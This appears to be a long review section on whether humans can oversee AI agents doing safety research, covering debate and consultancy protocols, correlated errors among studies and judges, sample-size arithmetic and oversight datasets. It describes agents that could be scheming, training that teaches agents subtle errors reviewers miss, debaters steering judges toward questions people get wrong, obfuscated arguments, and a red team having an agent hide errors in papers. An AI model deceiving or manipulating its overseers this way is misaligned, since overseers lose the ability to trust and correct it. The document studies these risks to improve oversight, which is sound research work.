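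Rare errors also take many reviews to study. Estimating what share of errors reviewers catch, to within ten percentage points, takes about 100 errors. If one change in 100 is faulty, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 changes, and someone would have to determine whether each one was faulty. Planting realistic errors in ordinary work, as Leike suggests, would need far fewer reviews.

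## Long research projects, where human judgement is itself unreliable

A reviewer who suspects a bug in a program can usually write a test to check. Many research questions have no such test, and experts who study the same evidence for months may still disagree. Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem for AI agents that do research on AI safety, where it matters a great deal.

Several researchers have proposed versions of a plan in which developers use today's agents to study whether the next generation is safe, then use that generation to study the one after it, with people doing less of the work each time. Each round would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to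 deceive anyone.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Their argument depends on how well people can judge different kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the answer | Proving a mathematical result |
| Fuzzy | There are no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree | Deciding what a research paper implies |
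| Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | There are no clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically flawed | Deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new agent |

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it, so their approval is a good training signal. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people also approve wrong answers, so training on their approval rewards those answers too.

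Work that looks clear-cut often requires judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenarios and how to interpret ambiguous responses.

Scientists have always had to make such judgements, and have often made them badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Griffin, of UK AISI, argues in the note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that safety research may lack a safe way to correct mistakes like this. A company can learn from letting a trading agent lose some money, but developers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence and fix it after the catastrophe.

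### Which errors survive review

Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50, 45 of them subtle.

Developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. It learns to avoid most of the obvious errors, which fall from 50 to 10, but reviewers rarely penalise the subtle ones, which stay at 50. Reviewers now find only 14 errors, so the agent seems to have improved enormously, but they still miss 46.

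Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises agents more strongly for that approval, and that agents will make mistakes that reviewers are not used to. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each report.

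The best experimental support for this argument comes from experiments on much shorter tasks, such as those in which RLHF made wrong answers and faulty programs harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues say that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research, but they have not measured whether it does.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

Errors can also arise when someone combines studies that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest an agent is safe but rely on the same theory of how agents behave. They give no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

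Suppose an assessor initially thinks an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten studies all conclude that it is not scheming. Each gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the agent is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten reassuring results is:

if the agent is not scheming: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

if the agent is scheming: 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

The results are about 3.5 billion times more likely if the agent is not scheming, so the assessor can practically rule scheming out.

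Now suppose that all ten studies assume the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, and that this has a 20% chance of being false. If it is true, the studies are as reliable as before. If it is false, every study gives a reassuring result whatever the agent is like. The chances become:

if the agent is not scheming: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.48

if the agent is scheming: 0.8 × 0.0000000001 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.20

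The results are now only 2.4 times more likely if the agent is not scheming, which leaves a 29% chance that it is.

| Reassuring evidence | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten studies with independent errors | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| One study that relies on the assumption | 23% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 29% |
| Ten studies that share it and are otherwise perfect | 17% |
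| Two groups of five studies, each group with a different assumption | 8% |

Ten studies that all agree are less reassuring here than one study. If each is right 90% of the time, at least one would usually disagree, so perfect agreement raises the chance that their shared assumption is false from 20% to 59%. Better studies help a little, but relying on a second, unrelated assumption helps much more.

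The result depends heavily on how the studies fail. If a false assumption turned each study into a separate coin toss, ten matching results would be very unlikely, and the chance of scheming would be only about 1 in 1,400. The calculation also assumes that scheming agents are no more likely than others to make the assumption false. They might be, because they have a reason to behave well in tests, and the evidence would then be weaker still.

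There is good evidence that AI systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), 15 models judged whether fixed claims were true, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much such correlation matters when several agents estimate the same quantity. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then m estimates contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

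m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

If the correlation between estimates is 0.25, ten of them are about as informative as three independent ones, and no number of them is more informative than four independent ones. This is only a rough guide to true-or-false judgements, but it shows why asking more copies of a model soon stops helping.

### When dividing the work helps

When a protocol divides a question about AI safety into smaller ones, some of those will still be fuzzy, and someone has to combine the answers. Debate treats the answers as steps in a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that are correlated in complicated ways. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are unsuitable for evaluating such assessments.

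Splitting a study into parts that are easier to judge doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. Suppose they judge a whole study correctly 70% of the time, or can split it into five questions and answer each correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the conclusion depends on all five answers being right, they will be right only 59% of the time, which is worse than without splitting. If the conclusion needs only three right answers, they will be right 99% of the time. This tolerance for error is the advantage of the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires. But if reviewers always get all five answers right or all five wrong, they will be right 90% of the time whether the conclusion needs three right answers or five. We therefore can't tell how much splitting helps without knowing which mistakes tend to occur together.

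Debate has an advantage here, because an opponent would look for this kind of weakness. In the example of the ten studies, the opponent would attack the shared assumption, and the judge would have one question to consider instead of ten. But the judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false. A judge who put this at 2% instead of 20% would conclude that the chance of scheming is 5% instead of 29%. And if the two debaters are copies of one model, it may not occur to either of them to question the assumption.

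In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that even a large team of crowd workers could judge new work in string theory by listening to debates about it. He is more hopeful about safety research, because developers at first need agents only as good as the best human researchers, and experts could judge the agents' work much as they judge a colleague's. He expects this to work better for research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than for research that relies on thinking alone.

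Other researchers hope that agents can learn from easier tasks. Carlsmith suggests that if people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on the third level, which nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that this evidence doesn't extend to the tasks where developers need it. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't fix that.

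Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of safety research. They could also let agents try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and have models replicate them many times. Replication would catch accidental errors, but ten replications by one model could share an assumption, just as ten studies can. Leike also says his team devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress on them.

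Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others launched in 2026, proposes to use theory to explain experimental results and make predictions, which further experiments would then test. Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so he is responding partly to his own warning. Resolution describes theory and experiment as two different filters for false progress. A result that looks good only because of a flawed experiment may contradict the theory, and experiments may contradict predictions based on a proof about an unrealistic model.

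Suppose agents produce 100 false results, of which experiments miss 10% and theory misses 20%. If the two fail independently, only two false results get through both. If theory misses all ten that the experiments miss, all ten get through and theory adds nothing. The approach therefore works best when the theory does not share the experiments' assumptions.

A proof also can't show that its definitions describe a real AI system. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that its own theories will be simplified, and that it is not confident automated research will succeed in time.

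### How well people judge long AI projects

No published experiment appears to have tested debate, critique or any other oversight protocol with people judging AI research that took days or weeks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says its authors know of no research on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Most of the existing evidence is about experts or AI reviewers working without a protocol.

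The closest test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents six days, $3,000 of model use and the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. They rejected both reports, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. One complained of "bizarre" experimental choices, and the other said the agent had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

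These graders had spent months on the same questions, which most supervisors will not have done. They also knew that an AI had written the reports. Because both reports were poor, the test cannot show whether the graders would have noticed a serious flaw in a convincing one. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have since released stronger models.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it listed the most serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So even if a critic finds every flaw, someone may still have to judge which flaws matter.

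Experts can also disagree about the quality of research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments by the NeurIPS conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper had one right verdict and the committees made independent errors, each committee would have been right about 85% of the time, or less often if they shared some errors. Experimenters who use expert verdicts as ground truth for long research projects should expect a similar amount of error.

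#### Papers and data analyses

Planted errors avoid that problem, because the experimenter knows where they are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because each system missed some errors that others caught. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The agent in the wage study made a similar error when it dropped people without a recorded wage. Litvak did not count false alarms or test how well people find the planted errors.

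People and AI systems also notice different problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared their reviews of 72 data-analysis projects. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that people often overlooked, but they were worse at interpreting the statistics and applying subject knowledge. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers raised some valid points that no person had raised, but their criticisms overlapped with one another much more than those of the human reviewers did. A panel of AI reviewers may therefore offer less variety than a human panel of the same size.

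#### Proofs and software

Mathematical proofs are precise, but experts still need a lot of time to check them. In 2026, the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), at least two specialists refereed each of the 39 resulting proofs, and seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that needed at most minor revisions. In October, First Proof began to include the burden of reading incorrect proofs in its evaluation.

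Expert checkers make mistakes as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, describe an apparent error that reviewers had to withdraw because software had dropped the line above a symbol when extracting text from a PDF. Answer keys can be wrong too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics test, FrontierMath.

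In software, people often do not review the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and for 59% of those, all the reviewers were other agents. Some people may have read the changes without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

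### Judging answers without an answer key

People may be able to judge whether a particular criticism of an answer is valid even when nobody knows the right answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) based a test of AI systems on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They count an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly show that it is wrong.

1. A model writes a mathematics question and answers it. Other models look for flaws in both, and the researchers drop the question if any objection succeeds.
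2. A second model answers the question. The first either accepts the answer or objects, by pointing to a specific error or to a gap that makes the answer too hard to check.
3. The two models can debate the objection, and other models vote on it. If the vote is not unanimous, a person decides.

Eight models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. All the human adjudicators had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science, and they spent about 90 hours on the disputes. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their expertise. The resulting ranking of the models had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings on three mathematics competitions.

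Marro and colleagues also let each model replace the human adjudicators. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, produced almost the same ranking. They see this as a sign that a judge can handle disputes between stronger systems. But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and a judge can make quite a few mistakes without changing the order of models that differ so much. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a judge would reach the right verdict on each piece of work, which oversight requires.

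The rule that an answer stands unless someone finds a flaw also caused trouble in the physics debates, where nobody could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Here a critic can win by showing that an answer is too hard to check. This offers some protection against obfuscated arguments, but correct answers that are hard to explain will also lose.

Critics missed some wrong answers. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, and a model judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%). At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. For pairs of the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%, which they take as a sign that critics miss fewer errors as models improve. But the low figure could partly reflect shared errors, because accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, and two models that make the same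 mistake do not contradict each other.

Marro and colleagues say that their method suits fields where a small excerpt can prove an answer wrong, such as a false step in a proof or a test that a program fails. Some flaws in long research projects can be shown this way. In the wage study, a critic could point to the line of code that drops people without a recorded wage. But one of the experts' main objections to the agents' six-day projects was that the agents had chosen their examples badly, and judging that requires understanding the whole project.

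## Proposals for collecting better human judgement data

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), published a few months before the physics debates began, Irving and Askell argued that conventional machine learning experiments would struggle to show whether people judge well enough for debate to work. They asked psychologists and other social scientists to test this with people in every role until AI systems could debate. UK AISI's current list of open problems about human error draws on their list.

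### Finding good judges

Irving and Askell want experiments to show whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Honest debaters could usually win just because many people have little practice at lying, so researchers would have to train debaters and keep the ones who win most often before testing the judges. If they change the task, they may have to train new debaters.

A small trial shows how easily such an experiment can mislead. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the players drew on the picture and, at the end, one true pixel from each player. The honest player usually won. But a judge could identify the liar without weighing any arguments, by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because a person inventing a picture names details more slowly than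 one looking at it, but a trained AI system might not be slower. Irving and Askell suggest showing judges finished transcripts, which hide some of these signs of lying.

Irving and Askell also want to know whether some people are much better judges than others. They hope to find or train "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project found and trained forecasters. In that project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

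Researchers would have to test these judges again on new debates, because some people score well by luck. If 200 people all have a true accuracy of 70% and each judges 20 debates, the best tenth will average about 87% on those debates but only about 70% on the next 20. The second set of debates should also cover another subject, since a superjudge of physics debates may be an ordinary judge of legal ones.

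### Noise and systematic error

Researchers can raise accuracy by selecting better judges or by having more judges vote on each question. More judges help less when they make the same mistakes, because a vote tends to cancel noise that differs between judges but not systematic error.

If each of five judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with this probability:

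10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five judges are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they instead all get the same 20% of questions wrong and are each independently 87.5% accurate on the rest, each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors (%) | Majority correct, shared error on 20% of questions (%) |
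|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 78 | 77 |
| 5 | 84 | 79 |
| 25 | 98 | 80 |

The second crowd's majority verdicts cannot exceed 80% accuracy, however many judges are added. But with three judges per question, the two crowds' majority verdicts would be almost equally accurate. Unanimous mistakes would distinguish the crowds much better, since all three judges would be wrong on about 3% of questions in the first crowd and 20% in the second. Any study that collects several verdicts per question can report the rate of unanimous mistakes without collecting more data.

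Voting can also make judgements worse because, as Irving and Askell point out, majorities amplify bad judgement as well as good. If only 40% of people would answer a question correctly, a majority vote of five people is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right only 15% of the time.

To reduce systematic error, researchers have to change something the judges share, such as their training, their evidence or the wording of the question. Irving and Askell suggest asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, which may reduce some known biases. For example, most officials might say that dropping people with no recorded wage does not matter. They might answer differently if asked how many of every 100 participants without a job are still in the data.

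Researchers can sometimes detect a systematic error without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which economists sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical, which revealed bias without anyone needing to know which applicants deserved an interview. Irving and Askell propose adding a short debate about each résumé to test whether judges drop the bias once a debater points it out, or debate makes it stronger.

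### Confidence, discussion and time

UK AISI asks whether developers could improve training data by giving less weight to answers a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

With independent judges, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is 60% accurate gets 0.4. On a panel with one 90% judge and two 60% judges, the weighted verdict always follows the better judge and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for an unweighted majority. But if the "90%" judge is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time, the weighted verdict is right 60% of the time and the unweighted majority 65%. Researchers therefore need to measure calibration on the same kind of question before weighting judges by their confidence. Confidence is an especially poor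 guide when research makes people surer of an AI's wrong answer, as happened in the experiments on confirmation bias.

Discussion might correct an error that voting can't, if one member of a group notices it and can explain it. It also makes the members' answers less independent. UK AISI cites evidence that discussion can greatly affect a crowd's accuracy. To test this on AI outputs, experimenters could have judges answer privately, discuss the question in groups of five and then answer as a group. They would compare each group's final answer with the majority of its private answers. Each group gives only one final answer per question, so this study needs about five times as many people as one with single judges.

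UK AISI also asks whether giving people more time improves their judgements enough to make up for collecting fewer of them. With half an hour per question, an experimenter could pay three people for ten minutes each or one person for 30. If people are 70% accurate after ten minutes, a majority vote of three reaches 77% or 78% in the two crowds above, and the one person would need to beat that. Extra time may still be the better choice if it removes some of the shared errors, which adding people does not do. Some questions may not be worth the extra time. Research on decision-making suggests that people should settle both very easy and very hard choices quickly, and UK AISI wants to know whether they do this when judging AI outputs.

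### Reporting uncertainty when the questions change

Irving and Askell write that their "most powerful intervention is to give up". If experiments show that people judge certain kinds of question badly, developers can train AI systems to report uncertainty instead of answering those questions. People can then collect more evidence or take no action, which is usually the safer choice.

Skilled debaters may steer judges towards such questions. Suppose people answer everything correctly except one unusual kind of question, which makes up 1% of those they normally see. If debaters learn to end half of all debates on that kind, the judges' accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. Irving proposes that the protocol report uncertainty when questions drift away from those people are known to answer reliably. Developers can see where debates end by reading the questions trained debaters produce.

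Irving has also sketched a rule for when nobody knows which human answers are wrong. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses a test that marks at most a small share, ε, of questions as untrustworthy. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with his own. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after these replacements. A copy of Bob, saved before the debate, applies the test, so Bob can't adjust it to suit each argument.

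Nobody knows how large ε should be. Irving suggests raising it until the protocol stops producing useful answers and then lowering it slightly, but admits that this is not ideal. This method bases ε on what the protocol can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong. Measurements of human error on debate questions would give developers a better reason for choosing a value.

### Trials of whole protocols

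UK AISI wants small human trials of protocols that current models can't carry out well. One trial would repeat the OpenAI team's work on cross-examination, which later human debates left out. Experimenters could have pairs of debaters argue the same questions with and without cross-examination, and encourage the dishonest side to use ambiguous terms so that cross-examination has a problem to fix. The trial would also show whether the two-person teams that Barnes and colleagues suggested are a good enough substitute for copies of a debater.

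Another trial would have people play both sides of prover-estimator debate. The experimenters would test whether honest provers earn more than dishonest ones and whether people can give probabilities that are consistent with one another.

The agenda's newest proposal is to make small changes to a protocol's inputs and see how often the verdict changes. Judges disagree even about identical transcripts, so the study also needs to measure that disagreement as a baseline. If two panels that read the same transcript reach different verdicts 12% of the time, and two panels that read slightly different versions do so 15% of the time, the change in wording accounts for only about three percentage points. Without the baseline, the experimenters might attribute all 15 to the wording.

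### Research questions with known answers

These trials need questions with a ground truth, and hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks seldom have one. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of substitute.

One proposal is to apply sandwiching to research, with non-experts using different protocols to judge tasks that experts can supervise easily. Bowkis and colleagues particularly want tasks with correlated parts, which existing protocols handle badly. They are most worried, though, about tasks that experts also get wrong, which are not quite like the ones experts can supervise easily.

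The other substitute is finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. An agent could receive the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a project and try to continue it. The experimenters already know what the researchers found. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts work with agents on such problems while varying the team structure and review method.

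Finished projects go out of date quickly as test material, because newer models' training data will include the results. Using older models would make more projects available, but the agents tested would be weaker. The human participants must not know the results either, so the experimenters would have to block searches or use unpublished work. A project's outcome is also not always what a sensible judge would have expected from the first half, so with only a few projects, luck could determine which protocol looks best.

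Bowkis and colleagues also propose an adversarial test. A red team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team looks for them with the help of other agents. The test would produce a catalogue of the errors that get past each kind of review.

### How large a decisive study must be

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a protocol raises judges' accuracy from 70% to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent judgements they need in each condition is:

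n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n comes to about 1,250.

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, because some people are better judges than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. If each judge gives m answers and the intraclass correlation is r, researchers must multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 answers per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95.

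| Accuracies to tell apart | Independent judgements per condition | Judgements per condition, 20 from each judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 570 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 2,430 |
| 70% and 72.5% | 5,140 | 10,000 |

Researchers can avoid most of the extra cost if every judge uses both protocols, because a good judge raises the accuracy of both. They must then randomise the order in which each judge uses the protocols, which the COVID-19 experiment did not do.

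Most human experiments on oversight protocols have been too small to detect a five-point improvement. The last column of the next table gives the smallest difference each experiment could detect with 80% power if all its judgements were independent. The true figures are probably larger. For Khan and colleagues, the calculation assumes an even split between debate and consultancy.

| Experiment | People | Judgements | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
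|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 15 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 | 953 in total | 7 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 68 | 448 debates, 448 consultancies | 9 |
| *Confirmation bias*, web research | 106 | About 2,500 with suggested questions, 2,500 without | 3.5 |

With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the 3.5 points for the web research experiment would rise to about six. A small experiment that can reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more will usually miss a real benefit of five points, and when it does detect the benefit, it will overestimate its size.

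Rare failures are harder still to study. Irving says that experiments since the physics debates have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. If one debate in 100 contained such an argument, a study of 154 debates would have a 21% chance of including none. Judges might then appear to handle obfuscated arguments well even though they had not seen any.

Larger studies with lay judges are affordable. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an experiment on briefing people who evaluate claims, researchers paid US adults $7.50 for about half an hour. A debate study with 4,860 judgements of 11 minutes each would take about 890 hours and, at that rate, cost about $13,400 before recruitment fees. After exclusions, the misinformation experiment kept 749 of the 852 people who had accepted it. With similar losses, the debate study would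 have to recruit about 280 people to get the roughly 244 judges it needs.

Some recent work is already on this scale. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers planned to recruit 400 people and test how individual biases shift their verdicts. They also collected data that could be used to compare human and model judges, but chose not to analyse that data. Someone else could analyse it without recruiting anybody.

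The bias study used attention and comprehension checks that its published plan did not specify, and the misinformation study omitted the attention check that its plan included. These are small faults, but decisions about whom to exclude can change a result, so researchers should make them before they see any data.

### Data sets built for testing oversight

Lay judges are cheap, but the material they judge may be expensive to produce. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five data sets of long solutions in which experts have checked the reasoning or marked the errors.

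| Data set | Contents | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science | A model inserted errors, and the researchers revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | Mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | Experts made a model's false solutions subtler |
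| Python650 | 648 programming problems | A model inserted bugs, and tests confirmed them |

Marked errors let experimenters check whether judges reject a bad answer for the right reason. An official who rejects the wage study because of a harmless rounding error reaches the right verdict, but she would approve the next study that has missing people and no rounding errors. Marked errors would also show whether debaters on the correct side win by exposing real flaws or by making false claims.

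Experts often struggle to say what is wrong with a flawed solution. On the medical questions, a single clinician correctly classified 58% of solutions as sound or flawed, and described the same error as the reference clinician in 34% of the flawed ones. Nearly all the models tested did better. On the Lojban arguments, an expert identified 87% of the errors, far more than any model tested, but those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have caught up.

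Some of the ground truth is also uncertain. Neither of two clinicians agreed with the official answer on 97 of the 319 medical questions, and Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions from their main results. In CELS, they classed 890 of 4,843 sentences as ambiguous because the experts had not agreed on a flaw.

One clinician's answers also changed after the researchers revealed that the model got only 20% of the questions right. That clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. Even an expert's judgement of an argument can depend on what they have heard about its author, so experimenters should tell all annotators the same thing about the model.

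Irving hopes to see data sets that probe obfuscated arguments, along with more human experiments on debate. *FindTheFlaws* does not provide such a data set. For its science questions, the researchers asked experts for flawed solutions with a clear first error, which an obfuscated argument lacks.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, by Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, provides software for comparing protocols by how much they reward honesty. The demonstration had no human participants. It used 100 school mathematics questions, with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Some of the stronger models that presented arguments to the judge could use a calculator.

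The table shows the reward for honesty, measured as in the story experiments, except that an AI's score is now the probability the judge gives to the answer the AI defends. The published scores are twice as large.

| Protocol | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.14 to 0.18 |

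Debate performed best, but it added less than 0.1 to what the judge achieved alone. Being able to question a consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. Asking questions did not generally hurt people's performance in the story experiments, so the result may be specific to a weak model.

The same measure would work with human judges, but each consultancy question would need at least two people, because someone who has heard an AI argue for the true answer can't judge the question afresh when an AI argues for the false one. A debate needs only one person, because both arguments appear in the same transcript. Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at a protocol's worst results as well as its average, since a single mistake could be catastrophic. This also requires many judgements per question, because otherwise bad luck with one judge would look like a failure of the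 protocol.

### Who is collecting human data

Shi and colleagues collected the largest recent set of human judgements about AI safety tasks, in a project that included researchers at UK AISI and Resolution. They think collecting such data is urgent because the person at the end of the oversight chain is "fast becoming the weak link". Jain, who led the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, is supervising a project on human-AI teams that identify harmful conversations. The project is listed by SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and is meant to produce data sets and software that other researchers can use.

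The largest public source of money is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs with companies, charities and other governments. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had £27 million in total and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026 from more than 800 applications. Some of the projects are in cognitive science. The announcement describes only three of the 60, which concern a more transparent kind of AI system, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. None of these descriptions mentions collecting human judgements, so the £27 million total doesn't show how much money goes to experiments with judges.

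UK AISI planned a second round for summer 2026, but later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Its separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to its *Grants* page. Even a £50,000 grant would cover several times the lay judges' pay in the study costed above.

### Objections to collecting more data

Experts cost more. Each medical question in *FindTheFlaws* took two clinicians a median of 29 minutes each, or roughly 300 hours for all 319 questions. At an assumed $100 an hour, 4,860 half-hour expert judgements would cost $243,000. It therefore makes sense for experts to prepare and check the questions and for lay people to judge them. Irving and Askell suggest widening the definition of an expert to include people who know a sport, a hobby or local customs. Such people are easy to find, but questions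 about these subjects may not have much in common with questions about AI safety.

Online judges may secretly use AI. If people are 60% accurate alone, and a third of them copy the answers of a model that is 90% accurate, measured accuracy will be 70%. Those who copy will also make the same mistakes. The misinformation researchers looked for participants who answered too fast, repeated the same answer or put little effort into written responses. Someone who pastes in a model's answer could pass all three checks. Experimenters could have some participants work under supervision and compare their results with everyone else's. They could also allow AI use in one condition and measure its effect, since real supervisors will often have AI help.

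The most serious objection is that data on today's judges may not apply to stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite falling success rates in the four oversight games, which are one reason for concern. Irving and Askell share it, and worry most that a protocol will pass an experiment and later fail. They reply that people will stay the same as algorithms change, so knowledge about judges should last longer than knowledge about any one model. They also expect a finding that one protocol beats another to hold up better than a finding that a protocol works.

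The evidence for that last claim is mixed, because debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the AI debaters' skill, and whether it beat disagreement resolution depended on the model judge's ability. People's prior beliefs and shared mistakes may be more stable, but a stronger debater could still find weaknesses that no current model exploits.

Negative results are less vulnerable to this objection. If judges can't catch lies told by today's models, there is little reason to expect them to do better against more capable liars. Positive results need repeating with each generation of models. Researchers could keep a fixed set of questions, recruit new judges each time, and plot the judges' accuracy against the debaters' skill. Xu and colleagues note that it is still unclear which tasks benefit from human judgement as models improve, so the set should cover several kinds of work. If accuracy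 falls with each generation, developers will have some warning before the protocol fails.
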